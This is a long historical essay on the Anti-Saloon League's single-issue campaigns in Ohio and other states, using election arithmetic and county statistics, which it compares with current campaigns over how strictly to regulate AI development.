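# The Anti-Saloon League's state-by-state campaign and what it teaches about efforts to restrict AI development

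## What the Anti-Saloon League was and what AI campaigners want

The Anti-Saloon League (the League) was an American pressure group that campaigned only against the liquor trade. Church people in Ohio founded it in 1893. In 1919 it achieved its goal, a constitutional amendment that banned the making, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks throughout the country. The ban, known as National Prohibition, lasted from January 1920 to December 1933.

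The League asked each politician one question and, regardless of party, helped or hurt the politician at the next election depending on the answer. Some people who want American law to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) now address politicians in much the same tone. In October 2026, a group called Guardrails Action warned candidates in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

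### The saloon and the case against it

A saloon was a bar and, by about 1900, usually a retail outlet for a brewery. Railroads and mechanical refrigeration had let the big brewers ship beer across the country, and the brewers competed for sales by opening more saloons. According to Ohio State University's history of the brewing industry, many towns had one for every 150 or 200 people. At that density saloonkeepers could hardly make a living from drink alone, so they also ran gambling, cockfights and prostitution. To sell more beer, they put out free salty lunches and courted young men as new customers.

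The journalist George Kibbe Turner described Chicago's liquor trade in *McClure's Magazine* in April 1907, in an article that Ohio State University reprints in part. Chicago had 7,300 licensed liquor sellers and about a thousand unlicensed ones, against some 5,200 grocers. A man with two hundred dollars could open a saloon, because a brewery would supply the fixtures, rent, license and beer and recover the cost by charging more for each barrel. The city had tried to regulate the trade by doubling the license fee from $500 to $1,000. Turner reported that a few hundred of the poorest saloons closed, while the ones with gambling and prostitution survived and took over their customers. Turner wrote to shock, and with open contempt for the immigrants who drank in the saloons. Still, a reader who already disliked saloons could easily conclude from his account that the only solution was to close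 them.

Prohibitionists also accused the liquor trade of buying local government. A cartoon by Frank Beard in Ohio State University's collection shows saloon interests paying off politicians, tax collectors and criminal justice officials. But Columbia University Press' *Beer*, an extract from a history of American drinking, cites a 1901 report that described the saloon as the workingman's club, where men met and could get help from one another.

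Earlier reformers had mostly tried to persuade drinkers to give up alcohol voluntarily. Preachers and temperance societies spent decades on this, with results that disappointed them, according to Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011). The later movement used the law against sellers instead. Americans called people who favored legal bans on selling alcohol "dry" and people who opposed them "wet", and they applied the same words to legislators, counties and states. The labels referred to votes and had little to do with whether someone drank, so a legislator who drank could be a reliable dry.

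### One question, both parties

Two national organizations were working for a ban before the League existed. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, founded in 1874, had the motto "do everything", and its members took up women's suffrage, labor conditions and prisons as well as drink. *Humanities* credits the Union with opening political activity to millions of women but says it accomplished little toward a ban. That may be too harsh, since Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* names the Union as the League's chief ally in the campaign for the amendment. The Union was handicapped, though, because its members could not vote in most states.

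The Prohibition Party, founded in 1869, ran its own candidates against Republicans and Democrats. The League's founders ruled this out. In *The Anti-Saloon Conflict*, the minister Howard Hyde Russell, the League's first superintendent, quoted its constitution: "The league shall form no political party." Members of every party, including Prohibitionists, sat on its committees. According to the Westerville History Museum's *Anti-Saloon League Is Formed*, the League stayed out of a race when both candidates were dry, worked to defeat the wet candidate when the other was dry, and looked for a dry candidate to enter a party primary when both were wet.

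This could do more than a third party because a voter who crosses to the rival major party moves the margin by two votes, while one who leaves for a third party moves it by only one. Suppose that a Republican leads a Democrat by 5,100 votes to 4,900, and that 150 of the Republican's supporters care about saloons above everything else. If all 150 vote for a Prohibition Party candidate, the Republican still wins, by 4,950 to 4,900. If they vote for the Democrat, the Republican loses, by 4,950 to 5,050. In balance-of-power voting, a bloc too small to win alone decides close races between two larger sides. It works only if races are close and politicians believe that the bloc will cross over.

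The League's campaign was an example of single-issue pressure politics, in which campaigners judge every politician on one question and direct votes, letters and money accordingly, regardless of party. The political scientist Peter Odegard used the phrase "pressure politics" for the League's methods in his 1928 study of it. This approach depends on voters knowing where each politician stands. Modern groups often inform them by publishing scorecards that record or grade how each lawmaker voted, or promised to vote, on an issue.

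### From the town to the Constitution

The League sought to change American liquor law roughly one level at a time, from town to county, state, Congress and the Constitution. The lowest level was local option, a state law that lets a town, district or county vote to ban liquor sales within its borders. The League therefore needed some strength in the state legislature before it could win a single town this way. Once it had dry towns and counties, it could ask for a statewide ban.

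Each step made the next one easier. A state legislator from a dry county risked little by voting for statewide prohibition, as did a congressman from a dry state by voting for national prohibition. The last step, a constitutional amendment, was hard because it needed two thirds of both houses of Congress and then ratification by three quarters of the states, which at that time meant 36 of 48. But state legislatures did the ratifying, and the League had been working in them for twenty years.

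The Ohio League began at Oberlin on May 24, 1893, according to the Westerville museum, though Russell put the founding in September, when the League also opened its state headquarters. A national League followed on December 18, 1895. In 1905 the League helped defeat Ohio's governor, Myron Herrick. It announced its campaign for a constitutional amendment in 1913, and the elections of 1916 produced the majorities it needed in Congress, which approved the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917. On January 16, 1919, Nebraska became the thirty-sixth state to ratify it. Congress passed the Volstead Act to enforce the ban later that year. The Twenty-first Amendment ended Prohibition on December 5, 1933, and the League lost most of its influence.

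### Four demands about AI

People who campaign on AI tend to ask for "guardrails" or "regulation". Those words cover at least four demands, which would require very different things of a company and have different supporters and opponents.

The mildest measure AI campaigners want would require developers of frontier AI to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but nobody would have to approve a release. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few large companies make. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with duties of this kind. Public First Action, an advocacy group, is among the supporters. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported that the group planned to question candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general about transparency and whistleblower protection. Urwin's *These Super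 PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* reported that former Representatives Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, have formed super PACs to elect candidates who favor stronger rules. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

The main opponent of the state laws is another super PAC, Leading the Future. It has raised more than $100 million, Blavity reported, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is one of its largest supporters. In *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), a letter to Democratic members of Congress, the watchdog Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organizations objected that Leading the Future supports preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. One version of preemption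 is a freeze, a federal ban on making or enforcing state AI laws for a term of years. A company can oppose state laws without opposing disclosure, since it can accept one federal reporting rule and still not want fifty sets of state rules.

Mandatory testing or audits go further, because someone outside the company examines the model or the company's safety work. In May 2026 more than 60 allies of President Trump, including former White House adviser Steve Bannon, asked for a compulsory government review of the most powerful models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). Some of the companies want testing too, but they disagree about who should do it. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes their positions. OpenAI favors common national requirements for testing and independent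 assessment. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants outside evaluators to have offices and laptops inside each leading company, which Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a standards body that the industry would probably have to pay for. Elon Musk doubts that government officials can judge a model and would let competitors review it. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposes any new law and thinks market forces are enough. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants each company to ensure its own safety.

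A third group of campaigners wants limits on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They usually seek a moratorium, a temporary local or state ban on building new ones. New York has passed a one-year moratorium on the largest kind, and Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found candidates in both parties backing some sort of pause, including the Republican nominees for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez leads a federal bill with the same aim. Fear of AI itself plays a small part in the case for the bill. Resistbot's petition supporting it, *No More Blank Checks for AI*, focuses on electric bills, water, tax breaks and jobs, and the bill would lift the pause once Congress had passed safeguards on such matters. The Trump administration is on the other side, as are the many politicians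 of both parties who have welcomed data centers for their tax revenue and construction work.

The strongest demand is a pause or ban on more capable systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and the campaign group Food & Water Watch is collecting signatures for it. According to a Resistbot petition, the bill would halt the most advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and would prohibit systems that exceed human capabilities or that humans cannot control. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open call to prohibit superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety reported that 50,000 people had signed it. However, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supports the call, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it would only require adequate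 safety measures first.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which is easily mistaken for a demand of this kind. According to Fortune (2026), the signers asked the government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary, but they left open when to use them. Sam Altman of OpenAI supports "pacing" but has said explicitly that it does not mean stopping. Huang and Zuckerberg reject even a coordinated slowdown, and Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, count President Trump's resistance among the obstacles. The usual arguments against a slowdown are economic loss and competition with China. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), about 40 percent of the stock market depends on the AI story, and American companies and officials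 fear that slowing down alone would give Chinese developers the lead.

Politicians treat the demands as separate. When Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about both kinds of pause in August 2026, none endorsed Sanders's call to halt the technology, and two, Ocasio-Cortez and Representative Ro Khanna, supported some form of data center pause. About half did not reply. This separation complicates copying the League, which asked candidates a question that was close to yes or no. A lawmaker who votes for audits, against a data center moratorium and for preemption is hard to grade on a scorecard.

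### Would the League's methods work again?

Two quite different sorts of organization might use the League's methods. One is AI safety groups, which want rules because they think advanced AI could do grave harm or escape human control. They resemble the League more closely than the other sort does, since they want to restrict an industry that has far more money than they do. It is much less clear whether they have anything like the League's churches and voters. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI, has endorsers as far apart as the Congress of Christian Leaders, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the Progressive Democrats of America, but endorsing it does not commit any of them to judge a candidate on AI alone.

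AI companies that seek favorable rules are the other case. They have money and technical knowledge, and some openly ask for regulation. Critics suspect regulatory capture, which means shaping rules, or the agency that applies them, to serve the regulated industry or some firms in it. A company can pay for advertisements against a legislator as readily as a reform group can, but it is harder to see which 150 voters would cross party lines for it.

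Comparing the two campaigns' methods does not require assuming that their causes have equal merit. A reader may think Prohibition a mistake and AI rules urgent, or the reverse, and still want to know what moved legislators. It is harder to separate the League's influence from the effects of events around it. Humanities describes the League as a formidable lobby, but also judges that national Prohibition would probably never have come about if the United States had stayed out of World War I.

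## Ohio, 1893–1908: how the League learned to defeat legislators and a governor

Ohio shows what the League could do before the First World War helped its cause. Between 1894 and 1908, after first losing a bill in the state legislature, its organizers obtained three local option laws and unseated a governor. In November 1908 a different governor, under whom they had won the strongest of those laws, lost his election, and the brewers claimed credit.

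### Churches, pledge cards and paid staff

The League used churches as its local branches. Congregations already met every week, and their ministers could vouch for a visiting speaker, so the League had less need than most new reform groups to rent halls, find members or win strangers' trust. On an agreed Sunday the League's speaker took the pulpit, talked about saloons and what the legislature could do about them, and asked for money. Some people put cash in the collection and others signed cards pledging regular payments. In a passage quoted by the Westerville History Museum, Ernest Cherrington, a League leader who wrote its history, said the movement depended on the church "first of all, for financial support".

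A signed card also gave the League the name and address of someone who cared enough about saloons to pay to close them. The League compiled lists of dry voters, whom it could send the candidates' records on liquor bills before an election and ask to write to their representative while the legislature was sitting. A legislator who received two hundred letters could not easily tell how many other voters felt the same way.

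The system took years to pay for itself. According to the Westerville History Museum's *Growing Influence*, Howard Hyde Russell and the other leaders had to raise their own salaries during the 1890s. Their position improved after 1900. By 1908 all but four states had a league, and between 1905 and 1915 the number of cooperating churches more than doubled. A liquor trade publication warned that the League's people were "men with unusual ability, financial capitalists with very long purses", with well-paid attorneys and hundreds of thousands of subscribers. The writer presumably wanted to frighten the trade into organizing and may have exaggerated the League's wealth. But Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage*, which reproduces a history sympathetic to the suffrage campaigners, also says that the League attracted many businessmen, whereas earlier temperance groups had relied almost entirely on the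 churches.

Full-time superintendents ran the state leagues. They were chosen by their superiors in the organization rather than by the congregations that paid for the work. In 1903 Purley Baker, the Ohio superintendent, became head of the national League. The state organizations had shared little except a name, but under Baker they became a federation with a national leadership.

This was not very democratic, but it suited the League's way of working. Ohio usually voted Republican, and a vote among supporters on whether to campaign for a Democrat might well have split them. A superintendent could decide alone and have the decision announced from several hundred pulpits.

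Wayne Wheeler succeeded Baker in Ohio. Russell had recruited him from Oberlin College in 1893, when Wheeler was twenty-three. When the League needed an attorney, Wheeler studied law for four years while continuing to work for it. The Westerville History Museum's *Wayne Wheeler* credits him with more than 2,000 prosecutions under dry laws over a career that later moved to Washington. Prosecution mattered because owners could otherwise keep their saloons open after a vote to close them. Wheeler also tracked politicians, and an encyclopedia quoted by the museum describes the "card-index system of keeping tabs on public officials" that he used in dealing with Congress.

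The League's best-known asset, its printing plant at Westerville, came too late for the fights in this period. According to Ohio State University, the League moved from Columbus to Westerville in 1909 and operated the American Issue Publishing Company there. The plant eventually sent out some forty tons of material a month. The League beat a governor without it, which suggests that the church network and the voter lists mattered more than the plant.

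### Deciding whom to support

The League opposed wets and left drys alone, a rule simple enough for a superintendent to apply without calling a meeting. Staying out of races between two drys saved money and meant that dry legislators of either party had nothing to fear from the League. If both candidates were wet, the League's supporters had no reason to cross party lines in November, so it had to act before the primary.

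Judging politicians by their votes rather than their private drinking was also practical, because anyone could look up a roll call without relying on gossip.

The rule did not cover politicians who gave the League half of what it wanted. A group that accepts half-measures may get something from almost everybody, but politicians will learn that they can weaken its bills and keep its support. Punishing half-measures may drive away people who were fairly friendly. The League faced this choice in 1904.

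### Three laws and the choice of who votes

In 1894 the Ohio legislature rejected a local option bill that the League had backed, and the League set out to defeat members who had voted against it. Its workers did much of this early campaigning on foot or by bicycle. In one race Wheeler cycled from house to house campaigning against a state senator unfriendly to the League. The reprisals were slow to bring results. The Beal law did not pass until 1902, and for much of those eight years the League could barely pay its staff.

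The Beal law let the voters of a town or city decide whether to ban liquor sales there. The Brannock law of 1904 gave the same choice to residence districts inside cities, and the Rose law of 1908 gave it to whole counties. These differences mattered because the choice of voting area can decide the result even when nobody's opinion changes.

Suppose a city has 10,000 voters, 6,000 of them wet, and one of its neighborhoods has 650 dry voters and 350 wet ones. A citywide vote would keep the saloons open everywhere, but the neighborhood could close its own if it voted separately.

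The county vote also let dry rural voters close the saloons in a wet town. A town with 4,000 voters, 60 percent of them wet, would stay wet by 2,400 to 1,600 if it voted alone. If it voted together with a surrounding countryside of 6,000 voters, 60 percent of them dry, the county would go dry by 5,200 to 4,800, and all its saloons would have to close, including the town's.

A small change in who could vote, or where, might save or close hundreds of saloons, so the League and the brewers both had good reason to fight over the details of these bills.

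### The campaign against Governor Herrick

Myron Herrick, a Cleveland banker and former president of the American Bankers Association, won the governorship for the Republicans in 1903 by 113,812 votes. Democrats later alleged that Senator Mark Hanna, the Republican leader in Ohio, had secured the brewers' support by promising that Herrick would veto laws they disliked.

Herrick thought the 1904 Brannock bill went too far. He threatened a veto and worked to have the bill sent back to a conference committee, where members of both chambers settle a bill's final text. The committee removed the provisions that the liquor trade most objected to and the League's supporters most valued. Residence districts could still vote, but on weaker terms.

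Herrick could reasonably claim to have allowed a local option law. According to the National Governors Association's *Gov. Myron Timothy Herrick*, the changes he forced alienated pro-liquor leaders and some church representatives. The League treated him as an opponent and adopted resolutions against him in November 1904, a year before the election.

The League first tried to deny Herrick the Republican nomination, since Ohio usually voted Republican. It failed because George B. Cox, the party boss of Cincinnati, dominated the convention and backed Herrick. The League then turned to the Democrats, who had nominated John M. Pattison, a supporter of temperance.

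The League was taking a considerable risk. Theodore Roosevelt had carried Ohio for the Republicans by more than 200,000 votes in 1904, and no Democrat had won the governorship since 1889. If Herrick had won comfortably, the state's politicians would have known they could ignore the League.

Saloons were only a small part of the public argument. When the campaign opened on September 23, 1905, Herrick spoke at Bellefontaine alongside Senator Joseph Foraker and Vice President Charles Fairbanks, and asked voters not to embarrass President Roosevelt by electing Democrats. The Republican state chairman wanted to talk about the tariff. *Big Revolt On* (1905), a dispatch in the Democratic politician William Jennings Bryan's newspaper, dismissed both arguments and said "the real issue is Cox." It discussed bosses and graft at length but did not mention the saloon question. The League could make its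 case separately, in church, to people who might never have read a Democratic paper.

The election returns are from November 1905, though some accounts place the election in 1904 or 1906. Herrick lost to Pattison by 42,647 votes, 430,617 to 473,264. According to the Westerville History Museum, Republicans won every other state office that year.

### How many voters it took

Each voter who switches to the rival party changes the margin by two votes, so reversing a margin of *M* takes just over *M*/2 switchers. In an election with 950,000 voters and a margin of 40,000, about 20,000 people, or roughly 2 percent of voters, can change the winner by switching.

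The actual figures for 1905 are close to this. If 21,324 of Pattison's voters had chosen Herrick instead, Herrick would have won by a single vote, 451,941 to 451,940. Those voters were 2.3 percent of the 936,545 people who voted for governor. If they would otherwise have stayed home or voted for the Prohibition Party, rather than for Herrick, Pattison would have needed twice as many of them to win.

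The table applies the same calculation to three races, using the vote totals in *Ohio Governor Election Results 1901-1929*. The last column shows the smallest number of the winner's supporters who could have reversed the result by voting for the runner-up.

| Year | Republican | Democrat | All votes | Margin | Switchers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Herrick, 475,560 | Johnson, 361,748 | 866,351 | 113,812 | 56,907 (6.6%) |
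| 1905 | Herrick, 430,617 | Pattison, 473,264 | 936,545 | 42,647 | 21,324 (2.3%) |
| 1908 | Harris, 533,197 | Harmon, 552,569 | 1,123,198 | 19,372 | 9,687 (0.9%) |

A small bloc could have beaten Herrick, but the arithmetic does not prove that one did. Any group of 21,324 Pattison supporters was large enough to decide the election, whether its members cared about saloons, railroads or the governor's associates.

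Herrick would still have won in 1903 if 42,000 of his voters had switched to the Democrat, about twice the number that mattered in 1905. A bloc of 2 percent could decide the 1905 race only because something else had already made it close.

### Was it the League?

The Commoner (1905), Bryan's newspaper, listed the temperance vote as one cause of the defeat, along with a revolt against bosses and desertions over the Republicans' refusal to endorse railway rate regulation. Foraker attributed the defeat "solely to local causes", chiefly the revolt against bosses. The newspaper thought he was anxious to keep his own position on railway rates from being blamed, but it had its own reasons for bringing up the railroads. The National Governors Association adds that Herrick had to manage a splintered party and lost support among several factions. His veto of a bill to permit racetrack betting pleased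 the churches and annoyed leaders in Cleveland.

The case for the boss explanation is fairly strong. In Cincinnati, Cox's own city, a Democrat won the mayor's race by 15,000 votes. Cox admitted defeat in a signed statement and said he would retire from active politics. Democrats also won in Cleveland, and The Commoner credited them with a majority in the state legislature. It is hard to attribute all of that to the League, which was weakest in the big cities.

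Ordinary Democratic turnout may have mattered too. Between 1903 and 1905 Herrick's vote fell by 44,943, while the Democratic vote rose by 111,516. Even if every vote Herrick lost had gone to Pattison, the other 66,573 would have had to come mostly from people who had not voted for governor in 1903. *Big Revolt On* reported that the Democrats were trying to match the 478,822 votes Bryan had received in Ohio in the 1896 presidential election. Pattison came within 5,558 of that number. The comparison is rough because Ohio had more people by 1905, but it suggests that many of Pattison's voters were Democrats who had skipped some earlier elections.

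The League's best evidence comes from the rest of the Republican ticket. Andrew Harris, Herrick's running mate, won the race for lieutenant governor on the same day. The Latin Library's *Andrew L. Harris (1835-1915)* reports that he and the other Republicans on the ticket won by "substantial majorities". If the same people voted in both races, at least 21,324 of them must have voted for both Pattison and Harris, even if Harris won by only one vote. If he won by 20,000, the number would be over 31,000.

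The Brannock bill helps explain these ticket-splitters because it gave dry Republicans a reason to vote against Herrick but not against Harris, who had supported temperance measures for years. Anger at Cox alone is a weaker explanation. *Big Revolt On* claimed that Cox had chosen every Republican on the state ticket, and it told readers that rebuking him meant defeating them all. The railway question does not help much either, since Harris ran on the same platform as Herrick.

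Other complaints applied to Herrick in particular, including the racetrack veto. Voters may also have blamed the governor for Cox's influence more than they blamed candidates for lesser offices. Nobody asked the ticket-splitters for their reasons, so we can only guess how many of them the League persuaded. Probably the revolt against Cox and a good Democratic turnout cut the Republican lead, though not enough to defeat the rest of the ticket, and the League's campaign helped to defeat Herrick. He might have survived either the smaller Republican lead or the League's campaign alone.

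This uncertainty did the League little harm. The League wanted legislators to believe that it could end their careers, and a legislator who had won by a few hundred votes was unlikely to wait for a careful study. Herrick's defeat was especially useful as an example because he had offered a compromise. Other politicians could see that weakening one of the League's bills might be as dangerous to their careers as opposing it.

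### The brewers answer in 1908

Pattison died in June 1906, about five months into his term, and Harris became governor. Harris served most of the term, which ran until January 1909 because Ohio was moving its state elections to even-numbered years. The League had worked to elect a Democrat, but it got its strongest local option law under Harris, a Republican who had run on Herrick's ticket.

That law was the Rose law of 1908. It let a majority of a county's voters prohibit the sale of intoxicating drinks throughout the county for three years (Duncan 1908, in *Gassman v. Kerns*, an Ohio court case brought by a liquor dealer). It passed less than three years after Herrick's defeat, as one would expect if legislators had become afraid of the League. But Harris had backed temperance in the legislature long before this, so he may have supported the law even without fear of the League.

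The Republicans nominated Harris for governor by acclamation in 1908, but he lost to the Democrat, Judson Harmon, by 19,372 votes. The result would have been reversed if fewer than 10,000 voters had switched sides, a smaller share of the electorate than would have been needed in 1905. The brewers had also organized. According to Infoplease, the head of their state political committee told a secret meeting that electing Harmon had taken months of work by the trade and its allied clubs. He called the result "the collapse of the Anti-Saloon League as a factor in Ohio politics."

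His claim deserves the same scrutiny as the League's claim about Herrick. The Latin Library gives it some support. It attributes the liquor interests' hostility to the Rose law and judges that Harris was well ahead of public opinion on the subject. Only two Republicans on the state ticket lost, Harris and the candidate for treasurer, so thousands of people voted against the governor and for most of his party's other candidates, as they had in 1905. If ticket-splitting is evidence of the League's power in 1905, it is also evidence of the brewers' power in 1908. The treasurer's defeat is a reason for caution, since the Rose law does not obviously explain it.

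The brewers had enough people to attempt it. In 1912 Ohio had 14,210 retail liquor dealers, about one for every 69 men. If the number was similar in 1908, it would have been enough for two in three dealers to each persuade one Republican customer to vote for Harmon.

Wet voters can cross party lines as a bloc as easily as dry voters can, and dry victories give them a reason to do so. The liquor trade was slow to respond before 1908. Distillers saw the League as a threat, but many brewers expected any ban to exempt beer and left the distillers to fight alone. The Rose law closed beer saloons along with the rest. The brewers then built a permanent political organization in Ohio under Percy Andreae, and Infoplease puts the liquor forces' campaign funds at nearly $1.5 million for a single year.

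Harris's defeat also suggests that it is easier to punish a politician than to protect one. The League could beat Herrick by adding its votes to those of everyone else who disliked him, but to save Harris it had to make up for every other reason people had to vote against him. Some drys may have rallied to Harris, as the Prohibition Party's vote fell from 13,061 in 1905 to 7,665 in 1908. Even if he had won all of the remaining 7,665, he would still have lost by more than 11,000.

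Still, the brewers were wrong about the collapse. Hancock County voted under the Rose law on November 16, 1908, less than two weeks after Harris's defeat, and went dry. The Springfield News-Sun's *Looking back in Springfield* counts thirty-five dry counties by 1909. According to the Latin Library, the law enabled "well over half" of the counties to go dry, which would mean at least forty-five of Ohio's eighty-eight. On either count, the League was closing saloons across much of the state despite Harris's defeat. The legislature had already passed the law, and a new governor could not repeal it alone.

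The League had much more trouble when the whole state voted on liquor. Ohio State University describes Ohio as one of the most closely contested states, with well-financed opponents who repeatedly defeated statewide prohibition. In 1914 voters rejected prohibition and also abolished county local option, by a majority of 46,000. The drys narrowly lost another statewide vote in 1917 and won only in 1918, during the war.

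A referendum takes away most of the advantage of balance-of-power voting. A bloc of 2 percent could decide a close race for governor, but in a direct vote on banning saloons, the League needed another 48 percent as well. It could use its methods to persuade legislators to let counties vote, but then it had to find counties where most people already agreed with it.

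## Illinois, Maryland and the statistics of dry laws: where state campaigns worked

If the League could win a local vote only where most people already disliked saloons, its campaigns may simply have followed dry opinion. Comparing states is one way to check this. The League used much the same methods in every state, but some went dry early, some late, and some only when national Prohibition forced them to.

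### One organizer, two states

William Anderson led the League's work in Illinois and then, from 1907, in Maryland. The historian Thomas Pegram studied both campaigns, and the online encyclopedia Citizendium summarizes his findings. From 1900 to 1905, the League in Illinois pressed for a local option law and turned itself into an official federation of churches. The legislature passed the law in 1907. By 1910, 40 of the state's 102 counties and 1,059 townships and precincts had gone dry, including some Protestant areas around Chicago.

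Maryland never passed a statewide law against liquor. Vail (1985), in *Anti-Saloon League of Maryland, 1898-1924*, describes the state's League as having capable superintendents, including Anderson, and steady support from evangelical churches and wealthy donors. The League had enough money to fight Baltimore's political organizations on equal terms, and it expanded the state's dry territory. But it kept losing in the legislature, and in 1924 it gave up lobbying there.

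The usual explanations for opposition to dry laws are immigration, religion and big cities. According to Citizendium, the League made little progress in larger cities or among Catholics, Jews, Episcopalians and German Lutherans. Pegram writes that Anderson failed to adapt to Maryland's large German population. These factors explain much about who opposed dry laws within each state. Vail found that whether Marylanders lived in the city or the country predicted their views on temperance better than their social class did.

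Immigration and urban concentration explain much less about the difference between Illinois and Maryland. In the 1910 census, about 21 percent of Illinois residents were foreign-born, against 8 percent in Maryland. Chicago held 39 percent of its state's people and Baltimore 43 percent. On those figures, Illinois should have been at least as hard for the League to win as Maryland.

Party ties look like a better explanation. Pegram faults Anderson for attacking Maryland's Democratic Party and failing to make allies of its local bosses. Vail blames the legislature's habits of leaving local matters to each locality and trading favors extensively, which let Baltimore's wet bosses hold off a strong bloc of rural drys. A rural member might, for instance, leave Baltimore's saloons alone in return for votes on a road. The League was badly placed to compete in such trading because a single-issue group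 has no votes on other matters to offer.

In North Carolina, by contrast, the League worked with the Democrats who controlled the legislature. At the League's urging, according to NCpedia, they passed the 1903 Watts Act, which banned making and selling liquor outside incorporated towns.

The success in Illinois was also limited. A law that let townships and precincts vote left most of Chicago's saloons open, so the city's politicians had less reason to keep fighting it. Illinois did not enact a statewide ban until 1921, when national Prohibition was already in force. With only two states to compare, it is hard to say how much of the difference came from Anderson's quarrel with the Democrats and how much from the way each legislature worked.

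### Which counties went dry

Statistical studies can compare far more places. Andrews and Seguin (2015), in *Group Threat and Policy Change*, used a record of whether each American county and state had a dry law in each year from 1890 to 1919. In that period, 1,717 counties adopted a dry law at least once. Andrews and Seguin checked the record against the League's yearbooks and found disagreements in only 3.6 percent of cases.

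The method estimates how likely a wet county was to go dry in the next year, given its population and its neighbors' populations. A county enters the analysis when its state passes a local option law, since it could not vote to go dry before then. It leaves when it goes dry or when the state bans liquor statewide.

Immigration from Germany, Ireland and Italy made the most difference. Each additional percentage point of these immigrants in a county's population was associated with an 18 to 23 percent lower chance that the county would go dry in a given year. A point of Catholics, Jews, Episcopalians and some Lutherans, whom the study groups together as "ritualistic", was associated with a 2 to 3 percent lower chance. A point of Baptists, Methodists and similar Protestants raised the chance by only about 1 percent. Andrews and Seguin conclude that the strength of the ban's opponents mattered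 more than the strength of its supporters.

They report that a county with 9 percent immigrants had a 110 to 115 percent lower chance of going dry than an average county with 3.5 percent, which is impossible because a chance cannot fall by more than 100 percent. They seem to have added the effects of each percentage point instead of compounding them. Compounding their estimate gives a drop of about 72 percent, which is still very large.

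Immigrants in neighboring counties had the opposite effect. To measure it, Andrews and Seguin multiplied the native-born share of a county by the immigrant share of the counties around it. In an entirely native-born county, each additional percentage point of immigrants in the surrounding counties was associated with a 15 to 22 percent higher chance of going dry. They call this group threat, meaning that native-born residents used dry laws to defend their standing against newcomers nearby.

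This is plausible, and plenty of prohibitionist rhetoric supports it, but the data record only where people lived, so they can't establish how people felt. Residents of a county next to a wet town might also have objected to drunks coming home along their roads, whoever the drinkers were.

The results support the view that the League followed opinion, at least in where dry laws passed. Much of the map could have been predicted from census and church records. The timing is harder to explain this way. Between 1890 and 1910, the German-born share of the average county fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent, and the share belonging to evangelical churches rose from about 22 to 25 percent. These changes were small and gradual, while the area under dry laws grew sharply after 1903.

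Part of the reason is that legislatures were giving counties the right to vote on going dry, as Ohio's did in 1908. Andrews and Seguin take that right as their starting point, so they leave out the part of the process in which the League was most active. They acknowledge that they did not analyze organizations, so they cannot say whether a county with many Methodists went dry because Methodists disliked saloons or because the League had a Methodist church to organize in. Separating the two would require data on where the League sent its speakers and money, and some of those decisions would have to be unrelated to local opinion.

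*Closing Time* (Howard and Ornaghi, 2021), a study of the economic effects of dry laws, compared rural counties in the same state that had similar attitudes to alcohol but went dry at slightly different times. If there were more than a few such counties, the timing did not depend on opinion alone. An energetic superintendent could explain some of the difference, but so could a local scandal or the timing of a petition.

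Counties often reversed their dry laws. Of the 1,717 counties, 610 later repealed them, and 352 of those then went dry again. Some went back and forth a third time. In counties so evenly divided, a permanent organization that could force another vote may have mattered a good deal.

### Legislatures, referendums and defeats

By 1906 only Maine, Kansas and North Dakota had statewide bans. The table shows the states that joined them before the Eighteenth Amendment was ratified in January 1919. It omits a ban that Alabama passed in 1908 and had repealed by 1911. The dates and methods come from Beienburg, *Enactment of State Prohibition Laws, 1851-1924*.

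| Year | By the legislature alone | By popular vote | Dry states in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | Georgia | Oklahoma | 5 |
| 1908 | Mississippi | North Carolina | 7 |
| 1909 | Tennessee | | 8 |
| 1912 | | West Virginia | 9 |
| 1914 | | Arizona, Colorado, Oregon, Virginia, Washington | 14 |
| 1915 | Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa | | 18 |
| 1916 | | Michigan, Montana, Nebraska, South Carolina, South Dakota | 23 |
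| 1917 | Indiana, New Hampshire, Utah | | 26 |
| 1918 | Texas | Florida, Nevada, New Mexico, Ohio, Wyoming | 32 |

Other counts differ slightly, mostly because definitions of a ban vary. *Adjusting the Lights* (Poelmans and Taylor, 2022) gives 32 in one place and 33 in another, while Andrews and Seguin count 28.

Of the 29 states in the table, 18 went dry by popular vote and 11 by an act of the legislature alone. The popular votes count against the view that the League merely frightened politicians into passing laws their voters did not want. Voters in Idaho and Utah, two of the 11, later approved constitutional bans as well.

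Still, the dry states were unrepresentative of the country. *Rail Liquor* (Woodward-Burns, 2025) notes that the movement won its state bans especially in the South and West, and judges that the later push for a nationwide ban went against voters' preferences. New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and California had no statewide ban when the Eighteenth Amendment was ratified.

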